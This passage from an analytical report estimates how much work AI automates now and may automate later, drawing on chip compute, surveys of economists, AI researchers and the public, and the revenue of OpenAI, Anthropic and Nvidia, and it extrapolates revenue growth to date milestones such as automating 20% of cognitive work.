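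The methods treat cheaper models differently. DeepSeek's model can run many more sessions on the same chips, but Erdil expects harder work to need more computing power per task. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step work done by an agent. If this continues, the tasks AI automates last will be the ones where its advantage in speed and cost is smallest. Li and Bye count only hours and acknowledge that the quality of the work varies.

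AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, is more optimistic about efficiency. It projects that by the end of 2027, one leading company will run a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. That would equal 50 million people thinking at normal speed. The estimate relies on AI making large improvements to algorithms, which it has not yet done.

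The number of operations a second is also an increasingly poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. An agent working through a long document needs a lot of fast memory and good connections between chips, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that includes both. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cautions that GB300 chips achieved only about half the predicted output in a check with the Chinese model Kimi K3. It adds that much of the growth came from one unusually large improvement between chip generations, about 8-fold per chip, whereas Li's index predicts about 2.2-fold for the next.

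The chips produced by the end of 2027 look roughly sufficient for Davidson's 20% milestone, but probably too few for 100% unless efficient models become good enough to do most of the work. With the best models, those chips could supply between 4% and 20% of the hours that all the world's workers put in, if every chip ran agents day and night. The upper figure is equivalent to about 700 million workers. Companies will use many of the chips for training and research instead. However, agents often do in minutes what takes a person hours, and 20% of work by value requires less than a fifth of workers if AI starts with the best-paid tasks.

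Chips also have to meet demand for things nobody used to pay a person to do. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, AI able to do a task may be too expensive to use for it until more chips are available, and the compute needed to run copies of the AI would limit automation more often than in Davidson's simulations. So far, though, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

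## What economists, AI researchers and the public expect

Models of computing power leave out much that will affect when AI takes over work, such as regulation, public resistance and how quickly managers reorganise their staff. People can weigh all of this when they forecast, so surveys draw on evidence that no model contains. But a small change in a survey question can move the typical answer by decades.

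### Three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They also surveyed 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert forecasts, ran the study with academic economists. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on it, and the economists, AI experts and superforecasters were paid by the hour, so the answers are probably more considered than those in an ordinary poll. But only about 3% of the invited experts finished, and only two of the economists came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

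Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

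AI had to be able to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but nobody had to be using it that way. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median for the rapid scenario was 10%.

The 14% may understate the chance they give to near-complete automation of cognitive work, because the rapid scenario also requires capable robots. If AI could do all office work by 2030 but robots still struggled in most homes, the "moderate" scenario might fit better.

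The question also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose, which isn't quite the same as asking what will happen. Similar wording caused problems in an earlier survey of the Institute's regular expert panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the Institute first presented a figure of 23% for rapid progress as a probability. After criticism, it restated this as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The two differ because someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would think it very unlikely that most of them would.

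### What growth of 3.5% implies

Respondents then forecast US economic growth, both under their own expectations about AI and assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the median forecasts for average yearly growth in 2045–2049. The last column shows the range from the median pessimistic forecast (10th percentile) to the median optimistic one (90th percentile).

| Group | Own expectations | Rapid scenario | Range in the rapid scenario |
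|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' median forecast for US GDP in 2050 is $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, and $43.7 trillion under the AI progress they actually expect. Such AI would add about $11 trillion a year, or 25%, two decades after it arrived. This understates AI's full effect, because the lower forecast already includes a good deal of AI progress. The economists' forecasts for output per hour and the size of the workforce imply that GDP would be roughly 37% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

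That is about what the cost-saving formula would give if AI did all the work of cognitive occupations for free, since pay in those occupations makes up about 37% of US GDP. But the formula underestimates the gain when AI automates such a large share of work. In the simple task model, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, so bottlenecks alone can't explain the economists' answer.

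Slow adoption explains more of it. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. In their written explanations, they often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has before.

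Some answers suggest respondents didn't fully accept the scenario. Economists expect business and analytical jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same as today, even though AI in the scenario has long since surpassed people at much of that work.

The wording of the questions may also have kept the forecasts low. AI in the rapid scenario only has to match the cost of human work, so at first it might save employers nothing. Respondents also forecast growth only for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so a burst of growth in the 2030s would not appear in either answer. The $54.7 trillion figure assumes growth changes smoothly between those periods. The 3.5% is therefore better evidence of how slowly economists expect organisations to use AI than of what near-complete cognitive automation would be worth.

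### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was conducted in autumn 2023. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

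An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone for tasks by 2047 and the one for occupations by 2116. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and considering real examples may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite instructions to consider only when automation would be feasible.

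A second difference in wording had a smaller but still large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a given probability of success, such as 50%, and the other half gave the probability of success by a given year. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The 2047 date comes from giving the two methods equal weight, so few researchers may have had that year in mind.

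The forecast date for all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Both milestones include physical labour, so neither date answers Davidson's question about cognitive work.

There seems to have been no later survey on this scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April 2026, still treats the 2023 results as the most recent. The closest thing to an update is a smaller survey of LEAP's experts in April and May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. It defined AGI as AI on the market that meets two conditions:

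- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the 50% point to the late 2050s, more than a decade after the median date for full automation in Davidson's model. The definition doesn't quite match his, because it requires better work but allows AI that would be too expensive to replace anyone.

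### What 10,980 Americans expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 10,980 US adults for the Anthropic Institute. The survey asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. From easiest to hardest, as respondents ranked them, the tasks were:

1. writing routine business emails and documents
2. doing a small business's monthly bookkeeping
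3. preparing a personal tax return
4. drafting and negotiating a routine contract
5. building and maintaining a software product
6. carrying out and publishing a scientific study
7. running a small online business profitably with no employees
8. making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Opinions differed widely, even about what AI could already do:

| Task | AI can already do it | By 2030 | Never |
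|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and documents | 53% | 75% | 19% |
| Software product | 24% | 58% | 27% |
| Online business | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| Nobel-level discovery | 12% | 39% | 40% |

The median respondent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do six of the eight tasks and people would use it for 40% of the work it could do. Korinek and colleagues treat six tasks as equivalent to 71% of cognitive work. On these figures, people would use AI for about 28% of cognitive work (40% of 71%), or 18% of all work.

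They then ran each respondent's answers through their model. In the median result, the US economy is 8.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, which is close to their "substantial" scenario. A gain of that size in today's economy would be about $2.6 trillion a year. The middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the study, rounds the gain to 10% and adds that about a tenth of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

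The conversion from tasks to a share of work is fairly arbitrary, because each task counts for about 12% of cognitive work, whether it is a Nobel-level discovery or routine email. In the survey, people in cognitive occupations gave a median estimate that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27% of their own working hours. Using 27% instead of 71% would put the share of all work that AI can affect at 17%, below even the modest scenario's 20%. People know their own jobs better than they know contract law or laboratory science, which favours the lower figure, but they may overestimate how hard their own work is to replace.

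The figure for time saved is a survey estimate of how much time today's AI saves on a suitable task, but the model uses it for 2030. If AI improves by then, the estimated gain is too low.

Survey results also depend on whether the questions are about AI or about the economy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the public's median forecast for US growth in 2025–2029 was 2.4% a year. The AI expectations in the Anthropic Institute's survey imply about 3.7% a year over the same period. The second survey took place some months later, but the gap probably also arises because few people work out what their beliefs about AI would mean for GDP.

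### From 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year

Published growth forecasts differ far more than the typical answers in these surveys. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI could add to yearly growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, including most of the estimates from banks and international organisations. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 points. The other two are 18 points, from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model.

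These figures are not strictly comparable, since some measure productivity and others GDP, and the two largest seem to be total growth rates instead of additions to growth. But those differences are small next to the gap between 3 and 18, which comes mostly from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Korinek and Suh's 18% applies to a scenario in which AI automates all work within 20 years, while Acemoglu assumes that AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten. Researchers also don't always expect the high figures they publish. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said that he doesn't predict 30% yearly growth in the US over the next decade.

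Many of the low estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Cunningham, forecasts from the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both use the 23% figure from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, as Acemoglu did. A European Central Bank estimate also follows Acemoglu's method. If 23% is too low for today's general-purpose AI, the forecasts that use it are probably too low.

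Cunningham has argued elsewhere that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their respondents. Economists who assumed the same scenario for 2030 still gave very different growth forecasts, and these differences explained more of the disagreement than differences in how likely they thought each scenario was. However, the scenarios stop at 2030, while the long-range forecasts are for 2050. Two economists could agree on everything AI will do by 2030 but disagree about its progress over the following twenty years, and Karger and colleagues would count this as disagreement about economics.

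### Forecasts that can already be checked

Few respondents have a track record on questions like these, but AI has already reached or come close to some of the levels that LEAP's experts forecast for later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts' median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030 was 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time. Before that survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

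These examples exaggerate how pessimistic experts are. A forecast for 2030 or 2050 can be proved too slow before that date, but nobody can show that it was too fast until the date arrives. The examples also come from programming, where a computer can often check the answer and AI has improved unusually quickly. They are a reason to put less weight on LEAP's median date of 2050, but they don't show that the economists' growth forecasts are too low. AI could reach the rapid scenario early and still spread through offices as slowly as those economists expect. Their first growth forecast runs to the end of 2029, so nobody can compare it with the outcome until 2030.

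## What today's AI revenue says about the share already automated

Unlike surveys of what people expect AI to do, AI revenue is evidence of what it already does, since few firms keep paying for work that is no use to them. Revenue is hard to count, but estimating how much work each dollar buys is harder.

### From $2 billion to more than $100 billion

OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of the world's leading AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the two companies' run rates, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a year. Their combined run rate rose 50-fold between the start of 2024 and August 2026. In the table, OpenAI's figures for the start of 2025 and 2026 are the total minus Anthropic's.

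| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| October–November 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

In the most recent figures, Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

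The older figures are less certain because they come from executives' statements, press releases and journalists' sources. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) warns that companies may misstate their performance and that journalists' estimates vary in accuracy. A 20% error in any of these figures would be small compared with a 50-fold rise.

The research publication Exponential View estimated that generative AI as a whole had a revenue run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. By August it was approaching $200 billion. That is less than 0.2% of world GDP, which was $118 trillion last year according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

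### Run rates and money received

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, then adding the results (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). If customers paid $4 billion for usage in 28 days and $1 billion for a month's subscriptions, the run rate would be 13 × 4 + 12 × 1, or $64 billion.

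Because Anthropic is growing so fast, its run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. It took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its October run rate is 2.3 times that. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, which is much closer to the run rate.

The run rate is the better guide to how much work AI does now, as long as the latest month was typical. But one strong month can inflate it, as can payments from customers Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. Anthropic warns that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

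### Gross sales, net sales and dollars counted twice

Many customers buy AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, which keeps part of the payment. Suppose a bank spends $100 this way and the cloud provider keeps $60. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue, while OpenAI would record the $40 it receives. The bank has bought $100 worth of AI either way, so Anthropic's method is more useful for estimating how much work AI does.

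This difference produced a $20 billion gap between reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue in autumn 2026. In late September, news outlets put the figure at $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the company had told investors it was approaching $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* traces the higher figure to OpenAI's investors, who had included sales through partners to try to make the company comparable with Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) gives a similar explanation.

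The $70 billion figure was therefore wrong for OpenAI's own revenue, but it may be closer to what OpenAI's customers pay. If so, the two companies' customers were paying about $150 billion a year by late 2026, not $131 billion.

Adding up different companies' revenue creates the opposite problem, because the same dollar can pass through several of them. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for Cursor, a programming tool that runs on other companies' models. Cursor passes about $60 to a model developer such as Anthropic, which passes about $30 to a cloud provider for computing. Together, the three companies report $190 of revenue from $100 of spending. Exponential View's estimate avoids this by counting only what each company adds, which here is $40 for Cursor, $30 for the developer and $30 for the cloud provider.

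Including chip sales would distort the total even more. According to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia received $81.6 billion for its chips and other chip designers received about $15 billion. Companies buy most of these chips for work they hope AI will do in later years. Counting these sales as evidence of work already automated would more than quadruple the total.

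Published figures for "the AI market" differ so much largely because they cover different things. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares four for 2025:

- $37 billion for US companies' spending on generative AI (Menlo Ventures)
- $100–135 billion for the sellers' run rates worldwide
- $307 billion for "AI solutions" (IDC)
- $1.48 trillion for all spending on AI (Gartner).

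Dubach considers each figure correct for what it covers. The relevant figure for estimating the share of work automated is what final customers pay to use AI, so Exponential View's $175 billion is the best starting point.

### From revenue to a share of work

Davidson made this inference in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Estimates of the AI market then ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1%. He noted that AI's effect on GDP might be greater than its market size. If the market was $100 billion, his conclusion holds only if AI companies received more than a fifth of the value they created.

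That fraction is called value capture. On the invented island from the first section, the seller received $3 million for AI that did $8 million worth of work, so it captured 37.5% of the value. Measuring value by what people would have earned for the work gives:

*share of work automated = AI revenue ÷ value capture ÷ total pay for the work*

Total pay worldwide is about $60 trillion a year for all work and $20 trillion for remote work, with cognitive work somewhere between.

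| Revenue | Compared with pay for | 100% captured | 30% captured | 10% captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 billion, received over the past year | All work | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| $175 billion, run rate in June 2026 | All work | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| $175 billion, run rate in June 2026 | Remote work | 0.9% | 2.9% | 8.8% |

Using August's revenue figure of nearly $200 billion would raise the June results by about a seventh. The share of value that AI sellers capture matters much more, since it changes the results tenfold. AI has automated 1% of all work if sellers capture 29% of the value, and more than 1% if they capture less.

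An estimate that doesn't use revenue falls inside this range. Korinek and colleagues calculated that people in the US used AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If that were true worldwide, $175 billion of revenue would imply value capture of about 21%. But the 1.4% includes tasks where AI helps but a person still does most of the work, so the share AI has automated should be lower and value capture higher. People in poorer countries also use AI less than people in the US, which should make the worldwide share lower still and value capture higher.

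### Gains that users keep

A firm has no reason to use AI that costs as much as it saves in wages. The firm also has to pay people to check the output, so AI companies normally can't capture close to 100% of the wages saved.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) estimates that by early 2026, US consumers were also getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. A year earlier, the figure was $112 billion. Most of the tools are free or nearly free. With 115 million users, the average gain is about $1,500 a year.

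At that time, customers worldwide were paying about $120 billion a year for generative AI. Its sellers were capturing less than 41% of the total value. Their share would be 41% if only US consumers gained from it, but people in other countries and businesses gain too.

However, much of what consumers gain from AI has nothing to do with paid work. Someone who chats with a free chatbot about a film gains something, but no worker used to be paid for that. Other free uses may replace paid work without producing any recorded revenue, such as when someone writes a letter to a landlord with a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer. The $172 billion is therefore good evidence that AI is worth more than its revenue, but it doesn't show how much more work AI has automated than that revenue suggests.

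The share of value that AI sellers capture also varies widely between uses. On OpenAI's GDPval test, GPT-5 saved a professional an average of 44 minutes per task and cost less than a dollar. If the professional earns $40 an hour, the time saved is worth $29 and the seller captures at most about 3% of it. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, a client who spent the full $150 budget on every project would pay about $950 per usable result at Claude Fable 5's pass rate, compared with the median freelancer's fee of $200.

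Cheap uses of AI strongly affect the estimate of how much work has been automated. Suppose customers spend $100 billion on expensive agents whose sellers capture half of the value, and $75 billion on cheap chatbots whose sellers capture 5%. The agents have replaced work worth $200 billion, and the chatbots $1.5 trillion. Together that is 2.8% of the world's pay, most of it from the chatbots. So the estimate depends most on the uses that earn the least for the work they replace, and revenue is the weakest evidence for those uses.

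Some automation produces no sales. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and Anthropic doesn't charge itself for that work. Firms can also run freely downloadable models on their own computers. This seems to be uncommon, at least among US businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that only 3.6% of those using Ramp, a platform for managing company spending, use open-source or Chinese models.

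### Falling prices

As prices fall, revenue becomes a poorer measure of the share of work automated. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost drops about 13-fold in a year.

To measure this, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for a tiny fraction of the price.

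If a firm pays $10,000 a year for AI that does $40,000 worth of bookkeeping, the seller captures 25% of the value. A year later, if prices for that level of performance have fallen 13-fold and the firm switches to the cheapest suitable model, it pays about $770 and the seller captures 2%. The AI does as much bookkeeping as before, but the revenue from it has fallen by 92%.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the price fall, 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. The rate for ordinary office work, such as bookkeeping, could be quite different from the rates on mathematics tests.

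*Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, makes a similar comparison for the US as a whole. Spending on AI computing grew more than 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while output adjusted for quality grew more than 21-fold, so each year a dollar bought nearly nine times as much AI output as it had the year before. The amount of human work a dollar replaced need not have grown as much, because people also use the extra output for harder problems, longer answers and things nobody would have paid a person to do.

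According to a forum summary of Exponential View's report *The State of the AI Economy*, each 10% fall in the price of tokens raises use by 12% to 18%. Spending then rises by only 1% to 6%, so revenue grows much less than use.

Customers also tend to move to better models instead of buying last year's performance at a discount, so revenue can grow several-fold while the price of a given level of performance falls sharply. Even so, the prices businesses pay are falling. Fortune reports that among Ramp's customers, OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22% between the start of August and early September 2026.

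### Revenue that replaces no human work

The corrections so far have mostly raised the estimate of how much work AI has automated. Others lower it, because customers also pay for AI that doesn't replace work people used to do.

Some AI sales replace older software. If a company cancels a $1 million contract for translation software and spends the same amount on a language model, AI revenue rises by $1 million, but machines were already doing the translation. The same happens when customers of a dictation program switch to a chatbot. The revenue figures above include these sales, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how large they are.

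OpenAI also earns $3 billion a year from advertising in ChatGPT. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so this revenue is a poor measure of how much work the users get done. Excluding it is still a minor correction, since it is about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

Spending on experiments could be much larger. DeLong says nobody knows whether customers already find AI useful or are paying to build skills they expect to need for later models. Stanford's survey data suggest that much use is shallow. In 2025, 70% of organisations used generative AI in at least one part of the business, but the share using AI agents was below 10% in almost every kind of work.

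Anthropic's accounts are evidence that most of the money doesn't pay for trials. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent before. Around 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the past year. Companies do run expensive trials, but they rarely increase their spending ninefold on a product that doesn't work.

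A rising AI bill doesn't prove that AI is producing more value. Newer models often generate far more tokens before they answer, and agents use even more. In TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026), the Stanford professor Christopher Potts discusses "tokenflation", the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value it produces. If a firm's AI bill doubled because the model used twice as many tokens on the same reports, the formula would wrongly show twice as much automated work.

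These corrections would have to be very large to cancel out the gains that users keep. Even if half of the $175 billion replaced no human work, AI would have automated 1.5% of all work at 10% value capture on the rest, or 0.5% at 30%. About 1% is therefore a reasonable central guess, but 0.3% and 3% are both easy to defend.

### Work AI does and work it could do

Davidson used the size of the AI market to estimate what AI could readily automate, but revenue reflects only what customers use AI for. His inference was safer in 2023, when AI's limited abilities were enough to explain its small sales. By 2026, slow adoption could account for much of the difference between what AI could automate and what customers used it for.

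If firms use AI for only a tenth of the work it could profitably do, an automated share of 1% means that AI could readily automate 10%, and a share of 2.9% means it could automate 29%, well past Davidson's 20% milestone. Korinek and colleagues estimate a tenth for mid-2026, but their figure covers all the work AI can affect, including work it could only assist. Adoption is probably higher for work that AI could profitably take over, which would make the automatable share smaller. Given today's revenue, AI could therefore have passed 20%, but only if value capture is low and adoption is very slow.

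Sales can also stall while AI improves. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's own test of office work, but the company's annualised revenue barely moved in the month the model came out. People familiar with the matter blamed the model's weak launch.

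## Extrapolating AI revenue to larger shares

If AI revenue roughly shows how much work AI does today, its growth gives a rough way to date larger shares. A forecaster chooses the revenue that AI sellers would earn once AI had taken over a given share of work, assumes a growth rate, and calculates how long revenue would take to get there:

*years = ln(target revenue ÷ present revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)*

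Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a growth factor of 3 means that revenue triples every year. Customers now pay roughly $200 billion a year for generative AI. Reaching $1.8 trillion requires a ninefold rise, which would take two years if revenue tripled every year and 3.2 years if it doubled.

To find the target, the forecaster rearranges the formula from the previous section:

*target revenue = share of work automated × total pay for the work × value capture*

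Remote work pays about $20 trillion a year worldwide, so automating 20% of it would replace $4 trillion of wages. If AI sellers captured 30% of that, they would earn $1.2 trillion. The table starts from $200 billion and keeps the sellers' share at 30%.

| Share of remote work automated | Target revenue | Years if revenue triples yearly | Years if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.3 trillion | 0.4 | 0.6 |
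| 20% | $1.2 trillion | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | $3 trillion | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 100% | $6 trillion | 3.1 | 4.9 |

If sellers captured the full value of the wages, the last target would be $20 trillion, which would take 1.1 years longer to reach at threefold annual growth. At that pace, a tenfold error in the target would move the date by only 2.1 years, so the date depends mostly on the growth rate and how long it lasts.

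Going from automating 20% of cognitive work to 100% means a fivefold rise in revenue, provided value capture doesn't change. That takes 1.5 years if revenue triples each year and 2.3 years if it doubles. If revenue grew 1.7-fold a year, it would take three years, which is Davidson's median for the same step in capability. But revenue depends on use, which may lag well behind capability.

### Nvidia's revenue to $20 trillion

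In April 2025, Erdil applied the method to Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips. He chose it because it publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as to AI developers. His target was $20 trillion a year, the total pay for remote work, and he considered three ways revenue could grow:

- If revenue kept growing by the same percentage, it would reach the target in 7 to 8 years. This amounts to doubling about once a year. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and yearly doubling turns that into $20 trillion in 7.6 years.
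- If revenue kept growing by the same number of dollars, it would take centuries. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year, and $20 trillion is 250 times that.
- If the growth rate fell by about 30% with each doubling, the target would be roughly 20 years away.

His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was also 20 years, with about a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He rejected the centuries-long forecast because he expects that once AI has automated much of the economy, it will generate the money for more chips, factories and research.

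Nvidia's revenue has since followed the fastest of the three curves. It reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its annualised revenue rose by about $235 billion in that year, almost three times the $80 billion that linear growth would have added. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter. That is equivalent to 2.1-fold growth a year, so growth hadn't slowed by the end of the period. The company expects about $130 billion next quarter, a rise of only 12%, which is equivalent to 1.6-fold growth a year.

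If Nvidia's revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032. That target is too high, because Nvidia could earn $20 trillion from remote work only if AI sellers charged as much as the workers they replaced and spent all their revenue on its chips. If AI sellers captured 30% of the wages and spent half of that on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would earn $3 trillion, which it would reach in mid-2029 at the same growth rate. AI would do the corresponding work after these dates, because companies buy chips before they use them.

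### Targets from $600 billion to $100 trillion

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar calculation in 2025 to estimate when AI would account for 20% of US GDP, using the revenue of companies that sell AI. He expected these companies to earn about $20 billion that year, half of it in the US, and assumed that AI adds ten times as much to GDP as it earns for its sellers. Since 20% of US GDP is about $6 trillion, the companies would need US revenue of $600 billion, 60 times the $10 billion expected for 2025. Revenue had been tripling every year, and at that rate it would reach $600 billion in 3.7 years, in early or mid-2029.

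AI that accounts for 20% of GDP would have automated far more than 20% of cognitive work. In the US, 20% of GDP is about $6 trillion a year, which is about four fifths of the $7.4 trillion that remote jobs pay by Erdil's figures. Greenblatt accordingly expected full automation of remote work at about the time AI reaches 20% of GDP.

He thought growth would probably slow, and gave about a 35% chance that it would stay at least exponential and bring revenue above $600 billion before 2030. He also noted that the factor of ten might be too high. With a factor of three, the target would be $2 trillion and the date would be about a year later.

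So far, revenue is ahead of his assumptions. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined run rate of $131 billion. If half of that comes from the US, their US revenue would have to grow about ninefold to reach $600 billion. That would take until late 2028 if revenue tripled every year, or early 2030 if it doubled.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies to a far higher target of $100 trillion a year. It put their revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate they would reach the target around the end of 2031. The target is most of today's world GDP and well above the $60 trillion that all the world's workers earn, so AI could automate all cognitive work long before AI companies earned that much. A target of $20 trillion would be reached only 1.1 years earlier.

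At 4.1-fold growth, $20 billion would have become about $70 billion by autumn 2026, roughly half of what the two companies reached. Part of the difference comes from the starting figure, which was already out of date. The companies had a combined run rate of $30 billion by the start of 2026, and 4.1-fold growth from there gives about $100 billion.

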